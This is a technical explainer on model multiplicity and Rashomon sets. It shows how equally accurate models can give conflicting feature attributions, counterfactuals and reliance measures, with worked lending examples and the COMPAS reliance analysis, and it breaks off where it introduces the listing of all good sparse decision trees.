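# Model multiplicity and Rashomon sets: what the explanation of one model can and cannot show

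## Many good models, one deployed model, and what an explanation describes

Model multiplicity is the existence of several predictive models that perform about equally well on a task but differ in some way that matters. For example, a lender wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan. Its data scientists train many models on the records of past borrowers, and several score within a fraction of a percentage point of each other. The lender needs only one, so it deploys whichever scored marginally higher, or whichever the team knew best. When the lender later refuses an applicant based on the model's prediction and she asks why, it runs explanation software on the model and tells her that her short credit history counted most against her.

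That answer may describe the deployed model accurately. Another finalist might still have refused her mainly because of her existing debts, and yet another might have approved her. An overseer, someone responsible for supervising, auditing or answering for the model's decisions, has the same answer on file. Whether the overseer then understands why the decisions come out as they do depends on how much of the stated reason comes from the borrowers' records and how much from the lender's choice among models that did equally well on its own test.

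### Training, selecting and testing a model

A model here is a function that takes a list of features, such as income, outstanding debt and length of credit history, and returns a score. The lender compares the score with a threshold to make a decision. During training, an algorithm adjusts the function's internal numbers (its parameters) to lower the loss, a measure of how far the model's predictions fall from the recorded outcomes. A flexible enough model can also fit chance patterns in its training records, and it will then predict those records better than new ones. Developers therefore keep some records out of training and use them to test the model.

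Leo Breiman's *Statistical Modeling* (2001) describes a project from his years as a consultant. In the mid-1970s, the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to know if it could reliably predict from a compound's mass spectrum whether the compound contained chlorine. The project randomly divided 30,000 compounds of known structure into 25,000 for training and 5,000 for testing. Two standard methods were hard to adapt to the data, but a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes–no questions, was 95% accurate both on compounds with chlorine and on those without.

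Many teams split the held-out records into a validation set, which they use to choose among candidate models, and a test set, which they leave alone until the choice is final. When records are scarce, they may use cross-validation, holding out each portion in turn and averaging the results. These procedures all produce an average over many cases. Two models with the same average can make their mistakes on different people, and the average does not show which features either model used.

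### The Rashomon effect

In his paper, Breiman attacked his own profession. He estimated that 98% of statisticians practiced "data modeling", in which they assumed that a particular process (a linear regression, say) had produced the data, fitted that model, and drew conclusions about nature from the result. The other 2% treated the process as unknown and judged a model by how well it predicted. Breiman objected to the majority's approach partly because quite different models often fit the same data equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four people give very different accounts of the same incident.

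Breiman's simplest example is a regression limited to five of thirty variables, which can be chosen in about 140,000 ways. Generally, many of the resulting equations have an error within 1.0% of the lowest. Of the three he prints as illustrations, one uses variables 3, 8, 12, 17 and 27, another uses 5, 6, 15, 21 and 22, and the third uses 2, 7, 8, 11 and 28. Only variable 8 appears in more than one. Each equation therefore gives a different answer about which variables matter, and their errors are too similar to justify choosing one answer over the others.

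The algorithmic methods that Breiman favoured had the same problem. When he removed a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, with new random starting weights each time, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. He gives few details of either exercise, so they are better taken as a practitioner's report than as a measurement of how common the effect is.

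Breiman thought the lesson for data modellers was that their conclusions "are about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism". *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) likewise concludes that data modellers could not determine which of many different, equally good models generated the data. A lender's explanation to an applicant arguably has less to establish, since it need only describe the lender's own model. But an applicant who learns that her short credit history counted against her will probably take this as a fact about who repays loans, and an overseer may do so too.

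### The Rashomon set

Later authors turned the effect into a set that one can define exactly and, for some kinds of model, compute. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, start from a class of models, a loss, a reference model and a tolerance. Their Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose expected loss exceeds that of the reference model by no more than the tolerance. The reference can be a rule already in use, such as a flowchart in a hospital's emergency room. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, take as the reference whichever model has the lowest loss on the training data. Writing F for the class, L for the loss, f̂ for that best model and ε for the tolerance, the definition becomes

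R(ε) = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + ε }

or, in words, all models in the stated class whose loss lies within ε of the best model's loss.

The contents of the set depend on every term in that line. A Rashomon set of decision trees contains no neural networks, however accurate they might be. According to *CASHomon Sets* (2026), earlier work used a single model class to keep the computation feasible. The paper's own method searches several classes and their settings together. Widening the class can remove models from the set as well as add them. If the wider class contains a markedly better model, the best loss falls and the cut-off falls with it, so some models that used to qualify drop out.

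The Rashomon set also depends on the performance measure and the records used to compute it. A lender that counts wrong decisions may get a different set from one that scores how close the predicted probabilities come to the outcomes, since a model can sort applicants well and still be overconfident. Semenova and colleagues compute the loss on training data, whereas *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) uses test data and a reference model that merely performs satisfactorily.

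Raising the tolerance can only enlarge the set, and no value is the natural choice. But a finite test limits how small a difference in accuracy is worth considering. Suppose that two models give different decisions to 50 of 1,000 test applicants, and that one model is correct for 28 of them and the other for 22, a gap of 0.6 percentage points. If the models were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly half the time (the calculation is the same as for 50 tosses of a fair coin). A lender that deployed the leading model would be choosing on very weak evidence, and its choice would decide the outcome for all 50 applicants.

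### How developers arrive at one model

In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a systematic review of 80 papers, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) found that much of the formal research is limited to one class of models or one fixed dataset, and that most studies define "equally good" by loss alone. Under their own definition, two models match if they are within a set tolerance of each other on every performance measure in a chosen list, and the models are then compared in some further respect. Because the definition applies to pairs, model A can match model B, and B can match C, while A and C are too far apart to match. Anyone who wants a definite set of models therefore still has to name a reference model.

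About 35% of the papers in the review deal with predictive multiplicity, in which equally good models give different predictions for the same person. Equally good models can also give different explanations for the same case, whether or not their predictions agree, which is called explanatory multiplicity. Roughly a quarter of the papers cover other differences between models, such as how fair they are to different groups or how well they perform on unfamiliar data.

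Ganesh and colleagues also propose a way to describe how one model rather than another ends up in use. They divide developers' choices into intentional, conventional and arbitrary ones.

- An intentional choice is one that a developer makes knowing its effect and wanting it, such as picking a simpler model so that people can follow it, or adding a term to the loss that reduces bias.
- A conventional choice comes from habit, convenience or lack of alternatives, without knowledge of the effect. Adopting a popular type of network with its usual settings is an example. Where many firms share such conventions their models may behave alike, and a person whom one firm turns away may find that the others do the same.
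- An arbitrary choice has an effect that the developer can discover only by training the model and looking. The standard case is the random seed, the number that starts the computer's sequence of random draws.

They concede that few choices, if any, belong wholly to one category. A lender might pick a neural network partly because of published evidence and partly because its competitors use them. The division is meant as groundwork for future studies of how developers work, so it supplies a vocabulary but does not yet show how often firms choose arbitrarily. It is still useful to an overseer, because a lender that chose a simpler model on purpose can give the applicant a reason, which she can dispute, but it has no comparable reason for its choice of random seed.

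*Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (Brunet, Anderson and Zemel, 2022) distinguishes underspecification, a term it takes from D'Amour and colleagues, from the wider Rashomon effect. Underspecification means that a developer can hold the training data, model class, settings and optimisation method constant and still obtain many models with equal held-out performance, because training uses random numbers. The Rashomon effect also covers models that differ in type or settings. Breiman's network with 32 solutions, from some two decades earlier, is a case of underspecification. His five-variable regressions belong only to the wider Rashomon effect, since fitting a regression involves no randomness and the equations differ only in which variables the analyst includes. Even if a lender published its data, its model type and every setting, an outsider who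 used them to train a model might still end up with a different one.

The randomness in training a neural network has several sources. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) vary the starting weights, the order in which the network receives the training records, and dropout (a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training), one at a time, in pools of 100 models. They separately measure the number of good models, how much their predictions disagree, and how much the features behind a shared prediction differ. They find that having more good models does not necessarily mean more disagreement of either kind.

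### Attributions, counterfactuals and recourse

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. Many are feature attributions, which give each input feature a signed score for its contribution to an output. LIME fits a simple linear model to the complex model's behaviour near a single case and reports the linear model's coefficients. Gradient methods measure how the output responds to a small change in each feature. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which are meant to divide credit fairly among the features by averaging each feature's marginal effect on the output over all subsets of the other features. In *Can we Agree?*, Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) call SHAP the most popular of the methods that work on any model.

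Suppose, for example, that a model predicts the probability of default from two features, income and missed payments, and that its average output over a reference group of borrowers is 20%. Setting income to the applicant's value, while leaving missed payments as they are in the reference group, raises the average to 30%. Setting only missed payments to her value gives 40%, and setting both gives 70%. Her income therefore adds 10 percentage points if it is set first and 30 if it is set second, so its Shapley value is the mean, 20 points. Her missed payments add 20 or 40 points, so their Shapley value is 30. The two values sum to 50 points, the difference between the model's prediction for her and its average over the reference group.

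Every figure in that sum comes from querying one model. Suppose an equally accurate model gave 40% for income alone, 30% for missed payments alone, and the same 70% for both together. Its prediction for the applicant would be identical, but income would now be the main reason. Two good models can also disagree about whether the same fact about a person helps or harms her. Brunet and colleagues call two explanations contradicting when a feature has a positive score under one good model and a negative score under another.

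A counterfactual explanation states a change in the inputs that would have changed the model's decision. In *ElliCE* (2026), a decision is favourable when the model's score reaches a threshold, so a counterfactual for a refused applicant is an altered set of inputs whose score under that model reaches the threshold. Recourse is narrower, since it consists of steps a person can take to turn an unfavourable automated decision into a favourable one. "You would have had the loan if you were ten years older" is a counterfactual that offers no recourse, whereas one about paying off a credit card might offer it. Counterfactuals and recourse also depend on the particular model. An equally accurate model may place the boundary between approval and refusal elsewhere, and Brunet and colleagues point out that such a shift could make the recourse invalid.

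### Three sources of disagreement between explanations

Two explanations of the same refusal may conflict because they come from different explanation methods applied to one model, and not because of multiplicity. The methods can compute different quantities, such as a coefficient in a local linear model and a Shapley value. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with such methods, and 21 of them had often met these disagreements. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. The sample was small and came from American technology and finance firms.

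Randomness inside a single method can produce a conflict too. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, give the example of a credit model that refuses a loan with high confidence. One run of SHAP puts the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration at the top. A second run, on the same model and the same applicant, puts savings, checking account status and credit history there, with no overlap at all. The software has to fill in absent features from a sample of background records, 100 in their experiments, and a new sample gives new values. (Their term "explanation multiplicity" refers to disagreement across reruns of one pipeline. Explanatory multiplicity, despite the similar name, is a comparison between equally good models.)

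The remaining source of disagreement between explanations, and the subject here, is that the models themselves differ. Unlike the other sources, this one would remain even with better explanation software. Once an analyst has fixed how to fill in absent features, each model has exactly one set of Shapley values. Computing them exactly would end the variation between runs, although with d features it requires 2 to the power of d − 1 subsets per feature, or over 500 million per feature when there are 30. A regulator could end the conflict between methods by prescribing one of them. The lender's finalists would still be different functions, so their exact values under the prescribed method could still differ.

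A team that retrains a model and reruns the explainer cannot tell which of the two changed the explanation unless it holds one constant. Hwang and colleagues use separate seeds for training and for the background sample. They find that which source causes more disagreement depends on the dataset and the model, and that retraining generally matters more on the smaller datasets. They could not control all of the randomness inside the SHAP software. A difference between the explanations of two retrained models is therefore evidence of explanatory multiplicity only to the extent that it exceeds the variation from rerunning the explainer on one model.

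## Why equal accuracy does not fix the explanation: the mathematics

A test score such as accuracy or mean squared error averages over many people, whereas a local explanation depends on how the model's output changes as one person's features change. In a test of 10,000 records, one applicant accounts for a ten-thousandth of the score, so a model could behave quite differently on inputs close to hers while its score hardly changed. Brunet and colleagues start from this mismatch. Accuracy and Shapley values are different calculations on the same function, so models with almost identical accuracy can have very different Shapley values.

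Explanations of an individual decision depend on three properties of the model near the applicant: its prediction for her, its gradient (how steeply the output changes with each feature), and the position of the nearest decision boundary. Each can vary while the other two stay the same. Suppose a model gives an applicant a score of 0.40, and the score rises by 0.05 for each extra $1,000 of savings. If the lender approves at 0.50, she needs $2,000 more. An equally accurate model might have the same score and initial slope but rise more slowly after the first $1,000, so that she needs $6,000 more. Another might start at 0.40, dip slightly and then climb to 0.50 at $2,000 of extra savings, so that only the gradient differs. A third might score her at 0.30 with the original initial slope, then climb more steeply to reach 0.50 at the same point, so that only the prediction differs.

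Checking whether the good models give an applicant similar scores is therefore a poor way to find out whether the explanations of those scores are similar. Brunet and colleagues found a point in a toy dataset where networks trained from different random seeds made nearly the same prediction, but their gradients pointed in very different directions.

### Two correlated features

Linear models cannot bend in these ways, but they can still give contradictory explanations. Suppose the lender predicts how well a loan will turn out, on a continuous scale, from an applicant's income and monthly bank deposits. Both features have mean 0 and variance 1, so a value of 1 means one standard deviation above average. Their correlation is 0.95, because people who earn more generally deposit more. The true outcome is 0.5 × income + 0.5 × deposits, plus random noise with variance 1. The best weights are therefore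 (0.5, 0.5), which still leave a mean squared error of 1 because of the noise.

A rival model has weights (1.1, −0.1). Its predictions differ from the best model's by 0.6 × (income − deposits). The variance of income minus deposits is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.95 = 0.1, so the average squared difference in predictions is 0.36 × 0.1 = 0.036. The rival's mean squared error is 1.036.

An applicant at (1, 1) scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 under the best model and 1.1 − 0.1 = 1.0 under the rival. Her deposits add 0.5 to her score under the best model and subtract 0.1 under the rival, so depositing more would raise the first score and lower the second. An applicant at (1, −1) would score 0 under the best model and 1.2 under the rival. But a gap of 2 between income and deposits is more than six standard deviations, so a test set drawn from the same population will almost certainly contain no such applicant.

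If income and deposits were uncorrelated, the same change of weights would add 0.72 to the error, and the models would no longer count as equally good. The correlation lets one feature substitute for the other. The lender could therefore give a more stable explanation by reporting a single figure for income and deposits together, which would be 1.0 for this applicant under both models. It could not then tell her which of the two mattered, but its data provide little evidence about that anyway.

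### The ellipsoid of good models

The example generalises to any number of features. Write w* for the best weights, w for some other weights, and A for the matrix whose entries are the average products of each pair of features. (For standardised features, A is the correlation matrix.) At the best weights, the errors have no remaining linear relationship with the features, so the cross terms vanish and the extra squared loss of w is exactly (w − w*)ᵀA(w − w*). The Rashomon set at tolerance ε is then

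(w − w*)ᵀ A (w − w*) ≤ ε

which describes an ellipsoid centred on the best weights. Semenova and colleagues derive it for ridge regression, a linear regression that adds a penalty on large weights, and calculate its volume.

In the example, with ε = 0.036, the ellipse is about six times as long as it is wide. Along its length one weight rises as the other falls, and along its width they rise together. The borrowers' records therefore determine the sum of the weights well and the difference between them badly.

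To find out how far a single weight can move, change weight k by some amount t and let all the other weights adjust so as to keep the loss as low as possible. Minimising the extra loss under that constraint (with a Lagrange multiplier, say) gives t² / [A⁻¹]ₖₖ, where [A⁻¹]ₖₖ is the k-th diagonal entry of the inverse of A. The change stays within the tolerance if

|wₖ − w*ₖ| ≤ √(ε [A⁻¹]ₖₖ)

The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, is 2A here, so the bound can also be written as √(2ε [H⁻¹]ₖₖ).

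With a correlation of 0.95, [A⁻¹]ₖₖ is 1 / (1 − 0.95²), or about 10.3. At ε = 0.036, each weight can therefore move by 0.61 in either direction, from −0.11 to 1.11, and the rival is close to the edge of that range. By the same method, the score of the applicant at (1, 1) can range from 0.81 to 1.19. Her score therefore varies fairly little among models this good, even though either weight can be positive or negative.

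### When a sign can flip

A weight can change sign within the Rashomon set when the distance from its best value to zero is less than the bound, that is, when

(w*ₖ)² / [A⁻¹]ₖₖ < ε

The left-hand side is the amount by which the loss rises if the developer deletes feature k and refits the others. The feature's weight has the same sign in every model within the tolerance only if this increase exceeds the tolerance. In the example, the best model without deposits has weights (0.975, 0) and a mean squared error of 1.024, so a lender that treats a difference of 0.03 as negligible cannot say whether deposits help or hurt.

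The table keeps the best weights at (0.5, 0.5) and varies the correlation.

| Correlation of income and deposits | Extra error of the rival (1.1, −0.1) | Tolerance above which the sign for deposits can flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.720 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | 0.360 | 0.188 |
| 0.95 | 0.036 | 0.024 |
| 0.99 | 0.007 | 0.005 |

A correlation of 0.5 makes only a modest difference. The danger comes when other features can almost reproduce the one in question, which can happen with many features even if no single pair has a high correlation. (A total is an obvious case, since its components determine it exactly.)

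Brunet and colleagues apply this analysis to ridge regression to find out when Shapley values contradict each other. In their setting, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the applicant's value for it, so for a given applicant the Shapley value changes sign exactly when the weight does. If the features are independent, weight k can lie anywhere in an interval of width 2√(ε / (mₖ + α)), where mₖ is the feature's mean square and α is the strength of the penalty. The sign is therefore most likely to change for features with little variance and a best weight near zero. When two features have a positive covariance, the interval widens as the covariance grows.

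The penalty narrows the interval. In the example, adding α = 0.05 to the diagonal of A cuts [A⁻¹]ₖₖ from 10.3 to 5.25, so each weight can move about 28% less. An overseer should know that this extra certainty comes from the developer's preference for small weights, not from the borrowers' records.

### How large a share of the models are good

The ellipsoid describes how far good models can spread. Semenova and colleagues propose the Rashomon ratio to measure what fraction of the model class consists of good models. It is the volume of the Rashomon set divided by the volume of the model class. If a class contains 100,000 decision trees and 2,000 lie within the tolerance, the ratio is 2%.

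For an infinite class, the ratio depends on how much weight someone chooses to give each region of the class. *On the Rashomon ratio of infinite hypothesis sets* (2024) also ties the size of the set to a particular probability measure over models. Duplicates are another problem, because a linear model that includes age in both years and days has infinitely many pairs of weights that give the same function. Semenova and colleagues address this with a "pattern" version of the ratio, which counts models as one if they make the same predictions on the dataset. This is sensible for studying predictions, but it discards explanatory multiplicity, because two models that make the same decision on every record can still have different attributions.

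The ratio also eventually falls as models become more flexible. Semenova and colleagues fitted trees of increasing depth, or polynomials of increasing degree, to 52 public datasets. In every case, the best loss fell at first while the ratio held steady or grew, and then the loss stopped improving and the ratio dropped. A more flexible class contains more good models, but the number of bad ones grows faster. A tiny ratio for a neural network would therefore not be evidence that the good networks share an explanation.

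### The argument from noise

Some outcomes are unpredictable even with complete records. Two borrowers with identical files may fare differently because one loses her job. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue that such noise is one reason so many datasets have large Rashomon ratios.

Part of the effect is arithmetic. If one model is wrong in 10% of cases and another in 15%, flipping a random 20% of the recorded outcomes raises their error rates to 26% and 29%. This noise shrinks the gap from 5 percentage points to 3, so with a tolerance of 4 points the weaker model now joins the set.

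The main argument of the 2023 paper runs through the analyst:

1. Noise increases the variance of the loss.
2. Performance on the training data then becomes a worse guide to performance on new data.
3. The analyst notices this in cross-validation and switches to a simpler class of models.
4. In the simpler class, a larger fraction of the models are close to the best.

For the third step, Semenova and colleagues simulated an analyst who picks the depth of a decision tree by cross-validation, and the chosen depth fell as they added noise. For the fourth, they computed Rashomon ratios on 19 datasets and found that more complex model classes had lower ratios. They also proved this for decision trees, under assumptions they consider typical in practice.

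Noise appears to matter even if the analyst changes nothing. The paper reports experiments on sparse trees of depth 4 that flipped up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 datasets and recomputed the whole Rashomon set 25 times at each noise level. As noise increased, the number of good trees rose on average, and their predictions grew further apart in most of the datasets, though not in FICO (a credit dataset) or Bar. One of the paper's theorems limits how much these predictions can differ. With a tolerance of 1 percentage point, two patterns of predictions differ on average on at most 13% of records if the best model's error is 5%, and on at most 45% if its error is 30%. The higher limit allows more disagreement but does not guarantee it, and the paper acknowledges that most of its support for the link with noise comes from experiments.

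The label-noise results rely on counting wrong decisions. With squared loss, noise in the outcomes does not affect the ellipsoid, because the matrix A contains only features. Semenova and colleagues noted in 2019 that the volume of the ridge-regression set does not depend on the outcomes. If the noise variance in the income-and-deposits example rose from 1 to 4, the best model's error would be 4 and the rival's 4.036, still 0.036 apart. But the gap would fall from 3.6% to 0.9% of the best model's error, so a lender that sets its tolerance as a percentage would get a larger set.

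The 2023 paper proves that, in ridge regression, noise in the *features* raises the Rashomon ratio. Such noise acts like a stronger penalty, which shrinks the set of good weights, as the formula for the ellipsoid shows. The ratio rises because the class of admissible models shrinks even faster. A higher ratio can therefore accompany a narrower range of explanations, which is a reason not to use the ratio to measure explanatory multiplicity.

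Rudin expects the Rashomon effect to be weaker where there is little noise. In computer vision, for example, whether a picture contains a chair is not random. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) describes another cause of the effect, which is that some datasets have a wide gap between the classes, and many different boundaries fit through it. The paper adds that datasets with extremely small Rashomon sets are easy to construct, although most real tabular datasets seem to have large ones.

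### What more data can remove

More records reduce the uncertainty about which model is best. If the lender fits the income-and-deposits model to 100 borrowers, the standard error of the weight on deposits is about 0.32, and the estimated weight is negative about 6% of the time, although the true weight is 0.5. With 1,000 borrowers, the standard error is 0.10, and the chance of a negative estimate is less than one in a million. In experiments on several datasets, Poiret and colleagues also found that explanations became more consistent as samples grew and had limited reliability below 100 records.

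Held-out records also help. With normally distributed features and noise, the lender would need about 450 of them for the expected gap between the best model and the rival to be twice its standard error. With a noise variance of 4, it would need about 1,800.

Fisher and colleagues distinguish the set of models that do well in the sample from the set that would do well in the whole population. More data bring the sample set closer to the population set. Semenova and colleagues give a guarantee for a single model chosen before seeing the data. If the model meets a fixed error limit in the sample, the probability that it also meets a limit 2 percentage points looser in the population is at least 55% with 1,000 records and over 99.9% with 10,000. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) extends this kind of result to recovering the whole set, with a margin that depends on how many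 models the set might contain.

But the population also has a Rashomon set, and collecting more of the same data does not shrink it. The rival is 0.036 worse than the best model at any sample size, so a lender with a tolerance of 0.05 will count the two as equally good however many borrowers it has on file. If income and deposits were perfectly correlated, the two models would have the same loss, and collecting more such records could not separate them.

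Different data would separate them, such as records of people whose income and deposits diverge. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) make this point about images in *Predicting is not Understanding*. If the training photographs show birds in nature and cars in cities, a model can classify them by the object or by the background. More photographs of the same kind repeat the correlation, so someone has to specify that the label refers to the object.

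By one measure, more data increase multiplicity. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) measures the size of the Rashomon set by counting patterns of predictions, and proves that at a fixed tolerance this size grows exponentially with the number of records. For example, if a class of models can produce any pattern and the tolerance is 5%, about 79 million patterns make at most five mistakes on 100 records, and over 20 quadrillion make at most ten on 200 records. Both are a vanishingly small share of all possible patterns. Whether more data reduce multiplicity therefore depends on what one counts, and for an applicant the relevant question is whether her own explanation changes.

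### How far the theory reaches

Whether the good models agree on the sign of a feature's effect can depend on the tolerance. In the example, deposits count in an applicant's favour in every good model at ε = 0.02, but not in all of them at ε = 0.03, even with the same borrowers. A developer could avoid defending one particular tolerance by reporting the value at which each sign first becomes uncertain, which is 0.024 for deposits.

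Extending the results to deep networks is harder. A smooth loss is approximately quadratic close to a minimum, but a network's Hessian cannot simply be put into the same formula. Many settings of the weights compute the same function, so the loss does not change along some directions in weight space, and the Hessian has no inverse. Good networks may also lie around quite separate minima, and an ellipsoid around one of them leaves out the rest. Unlike a weight in a linear model, a single weight inside a network is not an attribution to an input feature. Brunet and colleagues restrict their theory to linear models and use experiments for other models. Fisher and colleagues calculate how much or how little a good model can rely on a feature, but they left the calculation for neural networks as an open problem.

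Teney and colleagues train several image networks together and penalise them for having similar gradients, so that they rely on different features. But natural photographs vary in far fewer ways than their pixels allow. Two networks could have perpendicular gradients and still make identical predictions on every natural image, because their gradients differ only in directions in which no photograph varies. To prevent this, Teney and colleagues add a second penalty that keeps the gradients close to realistic changes. The linear example has a mild form of the same problem, since the two models differ in how they treat a gap between income and deposits, and few applicants have a large gap.

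A contradiction that is possible within the Rashomon set may be rare in practice. Models with a negative weight on deposits occupy only about 4% of the area of the ellipse at ε = 0.036, and a lender that refitted the regression on 1,000 fresh borrowers would almost never get one. Teney and colleagues trained their networks with a penalty that made them differ, so their results show that such models exist, but not how often ordinary training would produce one.

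## Computing over the whole set of good models

The Rashomon set of a linear regression is an ellipsoid, and a short formula gives the range of each weight. For most other models, researchers have to search for the most extreme members of the set, list every member, or draw a sample. One contrary model in a sample proves that good models disagree, but finding none does not prove that they all agree. If 1% of the good models contradict an explanation, 100 random draws will miss all of them about 37% of the time. Searching for extremes or listing every model can show whether all the good models agree, but only within the class of models that the researchers chose.

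### Model reliance

Fisher and colleagues measure a model's dependence on a feature by scrambling it. They give each person some other person's value for that feature, leave the rest of the record alone, and recompute the loss. The model reliance of a model f is the ratio

MR(f) = (expected loss of f with the feature scrambled) / (expected loss of f)

A value of 1 means the model predicts just as well without the information, and a value of 2 means its loss doubles. An analyst can also scramble several features as a block to measure how much the model relies on the group.

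In the lender's income-and-deposits example, scrambling deposits raises the best model's error from 1 to 1.5. It raises the error of the rival with weights (1.1, −0.1) only from 1.036 to 1.050, so the rival's reliance on deposits is about 1.01.

Model class reliance is the lowest and highest model reliance of any model in the Rashomon set:

[MCR₋, MCR₊] = [ min MR(f), max MR(f) ] over all f in R(ε)

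The last row of the table gives this range for the lender at ε = 0.036. (Fisher and colleagues cut their ranges off at 1, since a value slightly below 1 generally means that some good model has no reliance at all, and the table does the same.)

| Weights on income and deposits | Error | Reliance on income | Reliance on deposits | Reliance on both as a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.000 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.95 |
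| (1.1, −0.1) | 1.036 | 3.27 | 1.01 | 2.88 |
| (−0.1, 1.1) | 1.036 | 1.01 | 3.27 | 2.88 |
| All good models | up to 1.036 | 1.00–3.27 | 1.00–3.27 | 2.52–3.24 |

A low minimum means that at least one good model relies little on the feature, though the deployed model may still rely on it heavily. A high maximum means that at least one good model relies heavily on the feature, so an overseer who knows only the deployed model's accuracy cannot rule out that it does too. Firmer conclusions come from a high minimum, which means that every good model in the class relies on the feature, and from a low maximum, which means that none relies on it much and the developer could drop it with little loss of accuracy. For the lender, the ranges for income alone and deposits alone are too wide to support much of a conclusion, but the block has a high minimum, so every good model relies on the two together.

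Scrambling a feature shows whether a particular model uses it, while removing the feature and retraining shows whether the lender needs it. If the lender drops deposits and refits the model, the error rises only from 1 to 1.024, because the new model relies on income instead.

When features are correlated, scrambling one of them produces applicants who hardly exist, such as those with high incomes and almost no deposits, and part of the measured reliance comes from the model's errors on them. Fisher and colleagues therefore define a conditional version that swaps values only between people who match on the other features. Under this version, the best model's reliance on deposits falls from 1.5 to about 1.05, since deposits add little once income is known. But exact matches are rare when the other features are numerous or continuous, and estimating conditional reliance then requires further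 assumptions.

Fisher and colleagues find the two ends of the range without listing any models. They repeatedly minimise weighted sums of a model's ordinary loss and its scrambled loss. Each minimum is a lower limit on that sum for every model in the class, and together the limits enclose the whole range. For linear models and kernel regressions (which predict from a person's similarity to a set of reference cases), each step is a standard optimisation problem.

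### Race, sex and the COMPAS score

Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses a proprietary formula to score defendants' risk of reoffending. COMPAS does not use race explicitly, but critics worried that it might do so indirectly, through correlated features. Fisher and colleagues trained models on public records of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, to predict the defendants' COMPAS scores for violent reoffending. The analysis is therefore about how one might imitate COMPAS, not about who reoffends.

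They divided the features into an "inadmissible" group (race and sex) and an "admissible" group (age, number of prior offences and whether the current charge was a felony). They fitted a reference model from a flexible class of kernel regressions to 500 defendants and used the other 2,873 to evaluate reliance. The tolerance was 10% of the reference model's cross-validated loss.

| | Race and sex | Age, prior offences and felony charge |
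|---|---|---|
| Reliance of the reference model | 1.09 | 2.78 |
| Loss after retraining without the group, relative to before | 0.94 | 1.87 |
| Range over all good models | 1.00–1.56 | 1.77–3.61 |
| 95% interval for that range | 1.00–1.73 | 1.62–3.96 |

The minimum of 1.00 means that a model could imitate COMPAS well without using race or sex, though COMPAS itself might still use them. The maximum is more informative because it means that scrambling race and sex raises the squared error of any good imitation in the class by at most 56%. For the admissible group, the minimum of 1.77 means that every good imitation depends substantially on age, record and charge. Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex play at most a modest role in the score, and a smaller one than the admissible features.

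Applying the results to COMPAS itself, rather than to imitations of it, requires assuming that at least one good model in the class relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on proxies missing from the data. Simulations with a known truth tested what happens when the class is wrong. With linear models, the intervals covered the true reliance up to a moderate degree of nonlinearity, but not beyond it. They were about two to four times as wide as those from an ordinary bootstrap, which refits one model to resampled data. Larger samples generally made the failures worse, because the intervals narrowed around a biased estimate.

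The COMPAS result has two further limits. First, 3.61 is the highest reliance on the admissible features that any model in the class can have, good or bad, so COMPAS may rely on them more than that. Second, the admissible features are not cleanly separated from the inadmissible ones. Fisher and colleagues point out that prior misdemeanour convictions can act as a proxy for race where arrest rates differ between groups. A low reliance on race therefore does not show how much race affects the score through the defendant's record.

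The company that sells COMPAS could find out how much its own model relies on a recorded feature by scrambling that feature and measuring how much the model's predictions worsen, so it would not need a range over good models for this. Such a range is most useful to outsiders, or to an overseer who wants to know whether the deployed model's reliance was avoidable.

### Importance clouds

A range for each feature doesn't show how the features trade off. In the lender's table, reliance on either feature can reach 3.27, but no good model relies that heavily on both at once. Dong and Rudin (2019) keep this information in *Variable Importance Clouds* by plotting each good model as a point whose coordinates are its reliance on each feature. The cloud has as many dimensions as there are features, so they draw it as two-dimensional projections, one for each pair of features.

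If the cloud slopes downward, models that rely less on one feature rely more on the other. The lender's three models lie on such a slope, at (1.50, 1.50), (3.27, 1.01) and (1.01, 3.27). If the cloud slopes upward, one feature matters only in models where the other matters too. For linear models with uncorrelated features, Dong and Rudin prove that the cloud is an ellipsoid parallel to the axes. With correlated features the shape is more complicated, and they approximate it with a tilted ellipsoid, which works best when the tolerance is small or the correlations are weak. They also show that a model's reliance on a feature, unlike a regression weight, doesn't depend on the feature's units.

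Dong and Rudin tried the method on recidivism records published by the news organisation ProPublica, using logistic regression and decision trees, and also on coupon marketing and image classification. The importance of some features changed greatly between models of almost equal accuracy. For the recidivism data, an overseer would want to see the projection for race and criminal history. If it slopes downward, a court that chooses a model less reliant on race will get one more reliant on criminal history. Whether that is an improvement depends on how far policing has shaped the criminal records, which the cloud doesn't show.

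*Shapley variable importance clouds for interpretable machine learning* (Ning, Ong and colleagues, 2021) adapts the idea to Shapley values. Analysts who already use SHAP on one final model can instead pool SHAP results over many good models. The paper demonstrates the method on criminal justice data and electronic medical records.

### Listing every good sparse tree

Small decision trees are one of the few nonlinear model classes whose Rashomon set a computer can list in full. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) introduced TreeFARMS, an algorithm that does this.

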